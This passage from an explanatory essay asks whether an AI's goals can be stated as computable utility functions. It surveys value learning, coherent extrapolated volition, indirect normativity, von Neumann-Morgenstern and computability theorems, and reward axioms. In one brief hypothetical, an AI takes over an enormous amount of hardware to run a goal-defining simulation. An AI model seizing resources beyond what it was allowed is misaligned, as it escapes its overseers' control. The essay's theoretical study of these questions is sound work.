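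Petersen concludes that nobody can program a goal of any complexity in advance, so the AI would have to learn it. Learning is straightforward for goals that serve some further goal. If mining ore helps the AI make paperclips, it keeps mining, and otherwise it tries something else. A final goal, which the AI pursues for its own sake, is harder to learn. If the AI revises its final goal because the goal fell short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it had no standard, its goal changed but it didn't learn anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

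Petersen's solution is specificationism, a theory of practical reasoning on which people often start with a vague aim and reason their way to a more definite one. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to care about warmth and company instead of money, we could say that he has found a better means to happiness or a better goal, and Petersen sees no sharp line between the two. The standard for such reasoning is coherence, meaning that a person's aims and beliefs support one another and don't conflict. For instance, an AI whose definition of a paperclip both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to change something. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this kind of learning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

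His main example of how a machine might do it is the value learner, the main contribution of Dewey's paper. A value learner assigns each of many candidate utility functions a probability of being the right one, then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a machine can make either 100 paperclips, or 60 paperclips and 90 staples. One candidate utility function counts only paperclips, and the other counts paperclips and staples equally. If the second has a 30% probability, the mixed batch is worth 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 87, so the machine makes the 100 paperclips. If new evidence raises that probability to 60%, the mixed batch is worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 60 = 114, so the machine makes that instead.

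The machine in this example doesn't need a finished definition of "paperclip", but it needs a rule for what counts as evidence that staples are paperclips. Petersen admits that how to specify this rule in detail is a mystery, and that the proposal mostly replaces the problem of defining the goal with the problem of specifying the rule. Requiring the goals to be coherent doesn't solve this either. Petersen repeats the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone like Caligula could, with perfect coherence, want as much suffering as possible. Petersen thinks that certain beliefs any superintelligence would have can solve this problem, but someone would still have to program the reasoning that connects those beliefs to its goals.

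### What people would want if they knew more

Another way to avoid writing out human goals is to have the machine work them out from people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for the empty box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants the other box, which he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was.

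In the argument from volition, the word instead means a will or a direction. Dewey's construction leaves out Yudkowsky's meaning. With Fred as the agent, it assigns a utility of 1 to asking for the empty box, because that is what Fred does. A robot that adopted this utility function to help Fred would repeat his mistake.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. This is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, counting only where their wishes agree. The AI would start from detailed knowledge of people's brains and apply a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. He describes the dynamic only as "something complicated", and he warns that its name guarantees nothing, since one could give the same name to a procedure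 that imagines a person replaced by a potted plant and then decodes the waving of its leaves.

Yudkowsky listed some of what the dynamic would have to measure. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how far they contradict one another, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as he is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the spread and muddle grew too large, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and gave no formula for any of them. He thought writing the whole dynamic as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he planned to teach a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating.

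Any fully specified dynamic would give a formula that turns facts about brains into goals, so many such formulas exist. But Yudkowsky didn't have a way to tell which ones give Fred's volition and which give the potted plant's. Ten years later, Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, still counted coherent extrapolated volition among the candidates for the best solution. He thought it might be very difficult to implement, so he also looked for less ideal goals that would be easier to give to a machine.

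### A precise goal that nobody could evaluate

Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The entry *Indirect normativity* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought it was the first precise specification of a goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

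*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the proposal, which starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and then specifies an environment in which that brain will spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function U is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. This defines U more or less precisely without giving a practical way to compute it. The summary compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but complicated to compute exactly.

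Supporters of the idea replied that the AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, only reason about what it would probably produce. Prime numbers show that this can work. The number 2^(2^100) has about 4 × 10^29 digits, so nobody could write it out or count the primes below it one at a time. But mathematicians have proved that the number of primes up to a large number N is about N / ln N, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. When N is 2^(2^100), ln N is about 8.8 × 10^29, and the estimate is accurate to within about one part in 10^30.

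There is no theorem like that for centuries of human thought. An AI could be fairly confident that the simulated person wouldn't end up in favour of killing everyone, and this would rule out many plans. It would have much less evidence for choosing between two futures that both look good to people now. A machine might also become powerful long before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. Or it might decide that it had to run the simulation after all, and take over an enormous amount of hardware to do so.

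Christiano wrote down only part of the goal. His definition depends on a model of a particular human brain, which nobody had in 2012, so the largest term in his formula was missing. He still had much more than Yudkowsky did, because it is clear what the missing term would have to be.

### Was it a proof of concept?

The proponent had compared the mathematical expression of an AI's goals to a proof of concept. Engineers normally use the phrase for something crude that works, such as the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds and showed that powered flight was possible. The equivalent for goals would be a small program that reads a formula for its goal and acts on it, like the thermostat that predicts the number of uncomfortable minutes in a night. Such a program proves that some goals are computable, but not that the goals of every self-improving AI are.

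The proponent had no example, even a small one, and claimed only that a formula must exist. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without being able to produce it, and such proofs can be valuable. But this claim is trivial for an agent with finitely many possible histories, because a table of utilities exists whatever the agent's goals are.

The proponent's own theory also requires goals that a machine can use, because the AI has to judge changes to its goals by its current ones. It can't do that if its current goals are given by a table too large to store, or by a definition whose results it can't estimate.

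## Can every consistent pattern of choice be written as a computable utility function?

Dewey's construction works for any program because it scores the program's own actions. A utility function that scores only outcomes is more useful. Suppose a courier robot cares only about whether a parcel arrives on time, arrives late or gets lost. Anyone who knows how much the robot values each result and how likely each result is on each road can predict which road it will take, even in a town it has never visited.

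Some programs have no utility function over outcomes. A robot that always takes the left-hand road will choose the better outcome today and the worse one tomorrow if somebody swaps where the roads lead. No scoring of outcomes can describe what it does unless all outcomes are equally good to it. An agent must choose consistently to have a utility function over outcomes, and decision theorists have worked out what "consistently" has to mean.

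### From choices to numbers

At the start of the 20th century, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities made sense and argued that only people's choices gave a secure foundation. But a choice of tea over coffee shows which one the person prefers, not by how much. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by looking at choices between gambles, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms in roughly this form:

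- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

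The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function always has a higher expected value for the gamble the agent prefers. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line.

To assign utilities to the courier robot's outcomes, we can start with 1 for "on time" and 0 for "lost". By continuity, the robot values some gamble between these two as much as a delivery that is certain to be late. If that gamble has an 80% chance of "on time", the utility of "late" is 0.8. If the north road gives an even chance of "on time" and "late", independence lets us replace "late" with the equivalent gamble, which turns the north road into a 90% chance of "on time" and a 10% chance of "lost". A south road with a 95% chance of "on time" and a 5% chance of "lost" is better,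 with an expected utility of 0.95 rather than 0.9. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the robot's preferences determined the rest.

The theorem doesn't require the robot to contain these numbers. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild (2024) quotes the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that people behave "as if" they calculated expected utilities, whether or not they do. A utility function of this kind may be only an implicit goal.

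The theorem also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) notes that all the gambles must share one set of outcomes. Suppose a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. This breaks transitivity, but the loop disappears if we treat "soup when salad was available" and "soup when pie was available" as different outcomes. If outcomes include everything the agent did, we get Dewey's function again. The axioms can rule out a pattern of choice only if we fix the outcomes before looking at the choices.

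### Lives first, money second

Suppose a rescue robot ranks plans by the expected number of lives they save, and considers expected money only when two plans save the same expected number of lives. If we write outcomes as (lives, dollars), it ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), and (0, 1) above (0, 0). If each plan has finitely many possible outcomes, with whole numbers of lives and dollars and probabilities written as fractions, a short program can compare any two plans. The preference is therefore computable, and it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence.

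It breaks continuity, though. The robot might be offered either one dollar for certain or a gamble that saves a life with probability p and otherwise achieves nothing. If p is one in a billion, the robot takes the gamble, because it saves a billionth of a life on average. The robot takes the dollar only if p is zero, and there is no break-even probability in between.

So no utility function can represent the robot's preference. Suppose one did, with a utility of 1 for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 0), and some number c between them for (0, 1). A gamble with a c/2 chance of saving the life would have an expected utility of c/2, which is less than c, so the robot would take the dollar. But it takes the gamble, however small c is.

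If D is the number of dollars, the formula "lives + D/(D + 1)" ranks sure outcomes as the robot does. D/(D + 1) is always less than 1, so no amount of money outweighs a life. The formula fails only when we average its values over gambles.

Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that, without the continuity axiom, an agent that satisfies the other three still has a utility for each outcome, but that utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists in order, as a dictionary compares words by first letter and then by second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a simple case in which the list needs exactly two numbers. One outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. The agent then minimises the probability of that outcome and uses ordinary expected utility to break ties.

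So the rescue robot has a computable goal that a programmer could easily make explicit, but that goal isn't a single utility function. This only slightly weakens the argument from volition, because its proponent asked for goals in mathematical terms and never required them to be expressed as one number.

A critic might reply that nobody should build such a robot. It would spend any sum to reduce a risk by one part in a trillion, and it would consider money only in exact ties, which hardly ever happen. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only aims that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They add that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose that any two plans with different expected lives differ by at least 0.001 of a life, and that expected money never differs by more than $10,000. A robot that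 values a life at $20 million will then make the same choices as the first robot, since 0.001 of a life is worth $20,000 to it. Their choices can differ only if these limits don't hold, as when the robots might face any gamble at all.

### Comparing bundles of measured goods

The rescue robot could count lives and dollars, but quantities such as weights and volumes may have endless decimals, which a program can only approximate. A number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired accuracy, as programs can for 1/3 and π.

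Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, studied a consumer who compares bundles of such quantities, for example two kilos of rice with one litre of oil. They call a strict preference computable if some program can confirm that one bundle is better than another whenever it is, though the program may run forever when it isn't. They proved that a strict preference on these bundles is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function.

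Going from utility to preference is easy. The program calculates both utilities more and more accurately until it can see that one is higher.

Getting from preferences to a utility function takes more work. Unless the consumer is indifferent between everything, Richter and Wong's method sets up a collection of reference bundles. No two of them tie, and at least one falls between any two bundles that the consumer ranks differently. The method labels the reference bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1, in order of preference. To find a bundle's utility, the program compares it with more and more reference bundles. If the program has confirmed that the bundle is better than the one labelled 0.40 and worse than the one labelled 0.45, the utility lies between those numbers, and further comparisons narrow the range to any desired precision.

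Continuity follows from computability here, rather than from a separate assumption. A program that gives an answer has run for only a finite time, so it has read its inputs only to a finite accuracy. If it ranks one sack above another after reading both weights to a millionth of a gram, it must give the same ranking for any two sacks whose weights match these at that accuracy. Richter and Wong also give the program the code that generates each quantity, but continuity still follows, by a 1964 result of the logician Yiannis Moschovakis that they cite. A computable utility function therefore can't jump, for example by adding a point for having at least one kilo of rice.

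Whether a preference is computable can therefore depend on the form its inputs take. The rescue robot could compute its preferences when all probabilities were fractions. If the probabilities can be any computable numbers, it has to determine whether two plans save exactly the same expected number of lives, and no program can always do that.

The reason is the same one that makes indifference undecidable for consumers. Suppose a consumer wants as much rice as possible. One sack holds exactly 1 kilo. The other holds 1 kilo plus 1/2ⁿ kilos if a certain program stops at step n, and exactly 1 kilo if the program never stops. The second weight is computable, because running the program for 20 steps gives the weight to within about a milligram. But the consumer is indifferent between the sacks only if the program runs forever, and by Turing's theorem no general method can determine whether a program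 does. A patient consumer will eventually discover if the second sack is heavier, but may never learn that the sacks are equal.

MacIver (2021), in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, found the same difficulty in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If an agent can answer every question about its preferences, including ties, someone can search for its break-even probabilities by repeatedly halving the range. But if a break-even probability is 1/3, the search tries 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and never reaches it. The approximations can be as close as anyone wants, but they can't recover all the agent's original judgements. A program that declares a tie after finitely many steps would also declare one between gambles whose difference is too small for those steps to detect. MacIver admits that the problem disappears if all utilities and probabilities are fractions, but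 considers real numbers a better model of physical measurement.

In practice, a machine can treat any difference below a gram as a tie and lose almost nothing, but ties are then no longer transitive. A sack of 1,000 grams ties with one of 1,000.6 grams, which ties with one of 1,001.2 grams, but the third beats the first.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Richter and Wong's theorem covers choices between certain outcomes. Lopez-Wild wanted a similar result for gambles, partly to help scientists predict what an agent will do. The classical theorem for gambles guarantees that the agent has a utility function but doesn't always provide a way to calculate it. This matters most when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, as when an economist models next year's income with a bell curve.

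Lopez-Wild starts from simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes, all from a standard list, and whose probabilities are fractions. A preference is "computable continuous" if it meets two conditions. First, small enough changes to a gamble never overturn a strict preference. Second, for any simple gamble, one program can list every gamble better than it and another can list every gamble worse. The programs list whole regions of similar gambles because the gambles can't be listed one by one.

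In a 2025 paper in *Synthese*, Lopez-Wild proved that if such a preference also satisfies the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it has a computable utility function that the agent maximises on average. The method resembles the courier robot's scale. It assigns 0 to one gamble and 1 to a better one, then finds the utilities of other gambles by comparing them with mixtures of the two. It waits for strict preferences to appear and never has to detect a tie.

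The converse is only partial. A computable utility function gives a computable continuous preference if the set of outcomes is computably compact, which means roughly that whenever an endless list of small patches covers the set, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a set. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the theorem needs this condition, but unbounded utilities do cause problems. For example, suppose utility equals money and a gamble pays one dollar except for a 1-in-n chance of losing n² dollars. As n grows, the gamble becomes almost indistinguishable from a guaranteed dollar, while its average value falls without limit.

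Lopez-Wild's result supports the proponent's third premise better than any of the others. If an AI's preferences between gambles are computable in this sense and satisfy the axioms, the AI has a computable utility function over outcomes, and somebody could work it out from the preferences. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known, as in a lottery. For events such as elections or the weather, where the probabilities aren't given, Lopez-Wild shows in *Computable Qualitative Probability* how to compute an agent's probabilities from its judgements that one event is at least as likely as another, again under certain conditions.

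### A consistent shopper with no computable utility function

Both theorems assume a program that can compare any two options. Knowing that an AI is a program tells us only that its choices are computable, and those choices reveal some comparisons but leave others open. So the fact that an AI is a program isn't enough to show that the theorems apply to it.

Economists describe a shopper by a demand rule, which gives the bundle she buys at each combination of prices and income. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that these revealed preferences never form a loop. In classical economics, which ignores computability, some preference explains her purchases exactly when they satisfy this axiom.

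Richter and Wong point out that it isn't enough for a computable preference. Their example comes from a 1971 paper by Leonid Hurwicz and Richter and covers every combination of positive prices and income. A smaller example with made-up prices has the same pattern. A shopper with $2 to spend follows this rule:

| Price of rice per kilo | Price of oil per litre | Most rice she could buy | What she buys |
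|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 2 kilos | 2 kilos of rice |
| $2 | $2 | 1 kilo | 1 litre of oil |
| $1.10 | $2 | 1.818 kilos | 1 litre of oil |
| $1.01 | $2 | 1.980 kilos | 1 litre of oil |
| $1 + 1/k, for any whole number k | $2 | 2k/(k + 1) kilos | 1 litre of oil |

The rule is computable, because the approximate price of oil is enough to determine what she buys. It also satisfies the Strong Axiom. In the top row she buys 2 kilos of rice when she could have afforded a litre of oil, so she reveals that she prefers the rice. She never reveals the opposite preference, because whenever she buys oil, 2 kilos of rice cost more than the $2 she has.

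Suppose a utility function explains her purchases. Two kilos of rice must have a higher utility than a litre of oil, and the oil must have a higher utility than 1.818 kilos, 1.980 kilos and all the other amounts in the third column below the top row. Those amounts get arbitrarily close to 2 kilos. If the utility function were continuous, their utilities would approach that of 2 kilos and eventually pass that of the oil. They never do, so the function must jump at 2 kilos and can't be computable, because computable functions are continuous.

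In Richter and Wong's own example, the bundle at the top, x, is one unit of the first good and none of the second. The rule reveals that x is better than some bundle y, and that y is better than every bundle in a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … that converges to x. The same argument then rules out any computable utility function.

So the fact that an agent's behaviour is computable doesn't imply that it has a computable utility function, even if the behaviour is perfectly consistent. That inference would also require assuming that the agent's comparisons are computable for every pair of options, including pairs that its choices never settle.

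A simple utility function fits the shopper's choices. It gives 2 points for exactly 2 kilos of rice and no oil, 1 point for exactly a litre of oil and no rice, and 0 for everything else. The only obstacle to computing it is that no program can always tell whether a weight with endless decimals is exactly 2 kilos. If her scale rounds to the nearest gram, or if every weight is a fraction, the function becomes computable. Digital computers receive all their inputs in finitely many digits, so the obstacle may not matter much for real machines.

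Nobody could detect the problem from a finite record of purchases either. Richter and Wong proved that a computable utility function can explain any finite number of purchases that satisfy the Strong Axiom, as long as the shopper always spends her whole income. After the first 1,000 budgets at which she buys oil, the most rice she has turned down is about 1.998 kilos, and the utility function can fit its rise into the 2 grams between that and 2 kilos. The example refutes a general inference, but it is no reason to expect an AI to have goals that are uncomputable in this way.

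Conversely, a utility function can be computable when the choices that maximize it are not. In *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), an agent goes through an endless list of options, and its rule for choosing is computable exactly when the agent always stops after finitely many of them. Suppose the options are flats, each either good or poor. If every flat is poor, an agent with a computable rule still has to stop somewhere, say after the 50th, and take a poor flat. It would make the same choice if the 51st were good, because it never gets that far. So no computable rule can pick a good flat whenever the list contains one, even though the utility of each flat is easy to compute.

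### Rewards paid step by step

Programmers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning usually express a goal as a reward, a number that the system receives after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals fit this hypothesis. They treat a goal as a preference between gambles whose outcomes are histories of observations and actions.

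If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which the step changes that utility. The rewards then add up to the total change in utility. But calculating them may require remembering the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might be unable to do this.

Programmers often want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that this requires a fifth axiom. When the same extra step is added to the start of any two histories, the axiom requires the difference in value between them to be multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the extra step. The extra step can shrink the difference or remove it, but it can't reverse which history is better.

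Many ordinary goals break this rule. Suppose a robot visits two rooms equally often and chooses in each whether to have the lamp on. Its owner wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. Let the reward for "off" be 0 in both rooms. Lighting either lamp alone has to score better than lighting neither, so "on" must earn a positive reward in each room. But then lighting both lamps scores highest, which the owner doesn't want. The second lamp should be off if the first is on, and on if the first is off, so the earlier step reverses the preference in the second room.

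David Abel and colleagues identified this kind of failure in 2021, and Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work found a simple way to fix it by redefining the states. In the lamp example, letting the reward also depend on whether the other lamp is on is enough. The owner's goal was computable all along, and the failure arose because the reward couldn't take the other lamp into account.

Abel and colleagues also found that rewards can't express preferences about situations that never arise. For example, the owner of a building that never burns might still want a guard robot that would carry people out of a fire. No reward can distinguish that robot from one that wouldn't, because their histories in that building are identical. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a goal ranks policies only by the histories they produce. But people care about what others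 would have done, and a utility function over outcomes can't express this either.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a courier firm tells its drone to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping average fuel use within an allowance. Plan A delivers 1 parcel and uses exactly the allowance. Plan B delivers 3 parcels but uses a litre too much, so the drone prefers A. Plan C delivers nothing and uses a litre less than the allowance. Now suppose the drone must choose between a coin toss between A and C and a coin toss between B and C. Both stay within the allowance on average, but the first delivers an average of 0.5 parcels and the second 1.5. The drone therefore prefers the mixture with B, even though it prefers A to B on their own, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals violate both independence and continuity.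 A program can follow the firm's instruction, but no reward expresses it for all such choices.

Shakerinava and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to goals like the rescue robot's, which violate only continuity. The reward for each step becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent compares totals in that order. They proved that when the environment has finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less, some fixed, non-random rule is best from every starting point, as with ordinary rewards. An agent that must keep an average within a limit, like the courier drone, may have to choose at random, and its best rule may depend on where it starts. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using ordered rewards to put a safety limit, such as staying inside a sealed test environment, ahead of an AI's other aims. However, they offer no new training method and describe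 this kind of optimisation as still difficult.

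## Can a program pursue a goal it cannot compute?

A programmer can state a goal exactly in one sentence even if no program can compute how well a machine has met it. Suppose every possible universe has a number, and each number encodes a program, just as a program's file on a disk can be read as one long number. A universe has a utility of 1 if its program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so every universe has a definite utility. But a program that could calculate all these utilities would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

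Another such goal is that someone presses a button at some point in an endless future. The utility is 1 if anyone ever presses it and 0 if nobody does. We can write a history as a string of digits, one for each day, with 1 for a day with a press and 0 for a day without one. A program that reads 0001 can stop at the fourth digit and report a utility of 1. If the string is all zeros, the utility is 0, but the program can never safely report this, because a 1 might still appear no matter how many zeros it has read.

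Computer scientists call such a utility function lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approach the true value from below without being able to compute how close it is. Here the program's estimate stays at 0 until the program finds a press, then changes to 1. The same method works for the numbered universes, where the program runs each universe's code and changes its estimate if the code stops.

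The two goals are uncomputable for slightly different reasons. A universe's number is finite, so a program can read all of it but may still be unable to determine whether the code will stop. The button's history has no end, so a program can read only the beginning, and histories that begin with the same million zeros can have different utilities. The utility function therefore lacks the continuity that every computable function must have.

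### Pressing the button anyway

A machine can meet the button goal perfectly with one line of code that presses the button now. It never has to evaluate an endless history, because every history that starts with a press has the maximum utility of 1. To act well, a machine only needs to identify its best available action.

The halting goal can be just as easy to pursue. Suppose a machine can choose which of two programs will run a universe. One prints "hello" and stops. The other searches for an odd perfect number (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knows whether odd perfect numbers exist, but the machine doesn't need to know, because it can pick the program that prints "hello".

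If both programs are searches with unknown results, the machine has to guess, and no machine can always guess correctly. For any program that always picks one of two options, someone can write two programs, A and B, that both start by running this picker on A and B. A standard theorem lets programs refer to their own code in this way. Whichever program the picker chooses then loops forever, and the other one stops. So ranking the available actions is often much easier than evaluating the goal, but that depends on which actions are available.

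If a button jams until tomorrow, a machine whose goal is a press today has nothing left to try, while a machine whose goal is a press on any day, with no deadline, will fetch tools. This difference answers a sceptic who might say that a machine that presses the button today needs only the first goal, which is computable. The second machine could store the sentence "there is a day on which someone presses the button" and look for plans that provably make it true. Its goal would then be explicit but not computable. Without seeing the stored sentence, an observer could never rule out that the machine had a very distant deadline.

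A small change to the reward can leave the button problem with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later always earns more, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter argue that a best policy always exists in their setting if the utility function is continuous. This one isn't, because the reward approaches 1 as the wait gets longer but is 0 if the wait never ends. An agent that accepts a reward within a thousandth of 1 can still act at step 1,000.

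### Values for events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020) uses a version of the button to question whether utility functions should have to be computable. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, its preferences give each state a number, and a program can compute that number.

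People may find this view natural because an agent has to use its utility function, and it seems impossible to use a function one can't evaluate. But this is a strong requirement, because in a universe made of quarks, the utility function of an agent that cares about beauty has to include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The view also excludes the button goal. Demski grants that its defenders may welcome this because it removes a paradox about procrastination, but he thinks someone could reasonably have such a preference.

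Demski's alternative is a version of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability measures how welcome news of an event would be. The mathematician Ethan Bolker helped put it into axioms. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, an agent assigns probabilities and values to events, which can be anything it can think about, such as "someone presses the button one day". The value of an event must equal the average value of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't need complete worlds, because the agent can always describe an event in more detail.

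For example, suppose a machine assigns a probability of 1/2 to nobody ever pressing the button, 1/4 to the first press coming on day 1, 1/8 to it coming on day 2, and so on. The probability that someone eventually presses the button is then 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after one day without a press and to 1/9 after three. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of leaving the button to chance, so the machine can calculate those utilities with simple arithmetic, even though no program can compute the utility of every endless history. Pressing the button has a value of 1, so the machine would press it immediately, as Demski says.

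Demski would ultimately replace the utility function with expectations that the agent keeps revising by logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, in a way that no simple betting strategy can exploit indefinitely. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. Demski considers these beliefs coherent but adds that the agent's builders might strongly object.

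One commenter objected that the button goal is uncomputable only because Demski chose an awkward list of outcomes. If the list has just two entries, "pressed" and "never pressed", a table with two rows gives the utilities. Demski replied that the machine observes one day at a time, so two outcomes are too few to represent what it sees. The commenter answered that the machine could represent the days in its beliefs and leave them out of its utility function. The machine would then not have to work out the utility of an endless history, but it would still have to work out how likely "never pressed" is.

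A later reviewer showed that this can be impossible too. Suppose a random program is generated by coin tosses, and a device presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A machine can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program stops, which no program can calculate to every desired accuracy. A machine choosing between this button and a lottery with known odds can eventually confirm that the button is the better bet if it is, but no general method can always confirm when it is the worse bet. So assigning values to events doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate those values.

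The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and wanted researchers to understand the computable ones first. Another reviewer, Ben Pace, couldn't recall why it mattered that reductive utility requires computability. In reply, Demski admitted that he had combined several separate points into "a false dichotomy". Whether utilities belong to worlds or events is a separate question from whether they must be computable, so someone can keep utilities for complete worlds and drop the requirement that a program can compute them.

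Other commenters disagreed about whether an agent that is a program could have an uncomputable preference. One thought it sensible to want a certain program to stop, since anyone could build a device that pays out when the program stops, and added that a brain's judgements may only approximate what the person wants. Another replied that an agent's utility function comes from the judgements the agent makes, and a program can't make uncomputable judgements.

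The proponent's third premise depends largely on who is right about this. If an agent's goal is whatever its judgements favour, the premise is close to true by definition, but the agent can never be mistaken about what meets its goal. If judgements can be mistaken, a program can have a goal that it doesn't always judge correctly. The machine that stores a sentence about the button is a clear example, because the sentence's meaning doesn't depend on the machine's guesses about whether it is true.

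### Computable goals with no computable best choice

The endless list of flats was an example of the reverse, a computable goal with no computable rule for choosing well. This can happen even when the options are the points on a short line. Richter and Wong cite a 1958 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel for examples of computable functions with no computable maximum point.

One such function has the numbers between 0 and 1 as its options. To build it, we number every program that might generate a number and run them all in parallel. Once program k has produced its number accurately enough, we place an interval of length 1/4ᵏ around that number. Every computable number eventually gets an interval, but the intervals' total length is at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

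Every option starts with a utility of 1 and loses some for each interval it lies in. The first interval to appear subtracts up to 1/2, the next up to 1/4, and so on, with each penalty shrinking smoothly to zero at the interval's edges. A program can calculate any option's utility to within about a millionth by waiting for the first 20 intervals and ignoring the rest.

The numbers outside every interval are the best options, with a utility of exactly 1. They make up at least two thirds of the line, but no program can generate any of them, because every number a program can generate has an interval around it. A machine that chose its digits by tossing a coin forever would have at least a two-thirds chance of getting one.

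In practice, the machine could pick a fraction outside the first 20 intervals and lose at most about a millionth. A program can find a nearly best option this way whenever the options form a closed, bounded region and it can work out how similar two options must be to have nearly equal utilities. It then checks a fine enough grid of options and takes the best. It can repeat this with finer and finer grids, but its choice may keep jumping between distant options instead of closing in on one.

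Richter and Wong also proved that a common type of goal avoids the problem. A shopper with a computable utility function has a computable best bundle in every budget if the function is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. A function with dips scattered along the line is not quasiconcave, since a bad option can lie between two good ones.

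### Utilities without an upper limit

Uncertainty can make a computable goal unusable even when a machine has only two policies to choose from. Suppose the machine's utility is the highest number that ever appears on a paperclip counter. The machine doesn't know which program generates the readings, so it gives every possible program a probability that halves with each extra bit of code.

A short program might make the counter show 9^9, which is about 387 million. Adding the two characters "^9" turns this into 9^(9^9), a number with about 370 million digits. Two characters are 16 bits, so the longer program is 65,536 times less probable, but its reading is larger by a far greater factor. When the machine multiplies each reading by its probability and adds up the results, programs like these contribute ever larger amounts, so the total does not converge to a finite number.

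Making long programs even less probable doesn't help. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, and assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each probability. The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces when its input is 0. B(n) exceeds any computable function infinitely often, so it repeatedly outpaces the shrinking probabilities. For infinitely many environments, utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1.

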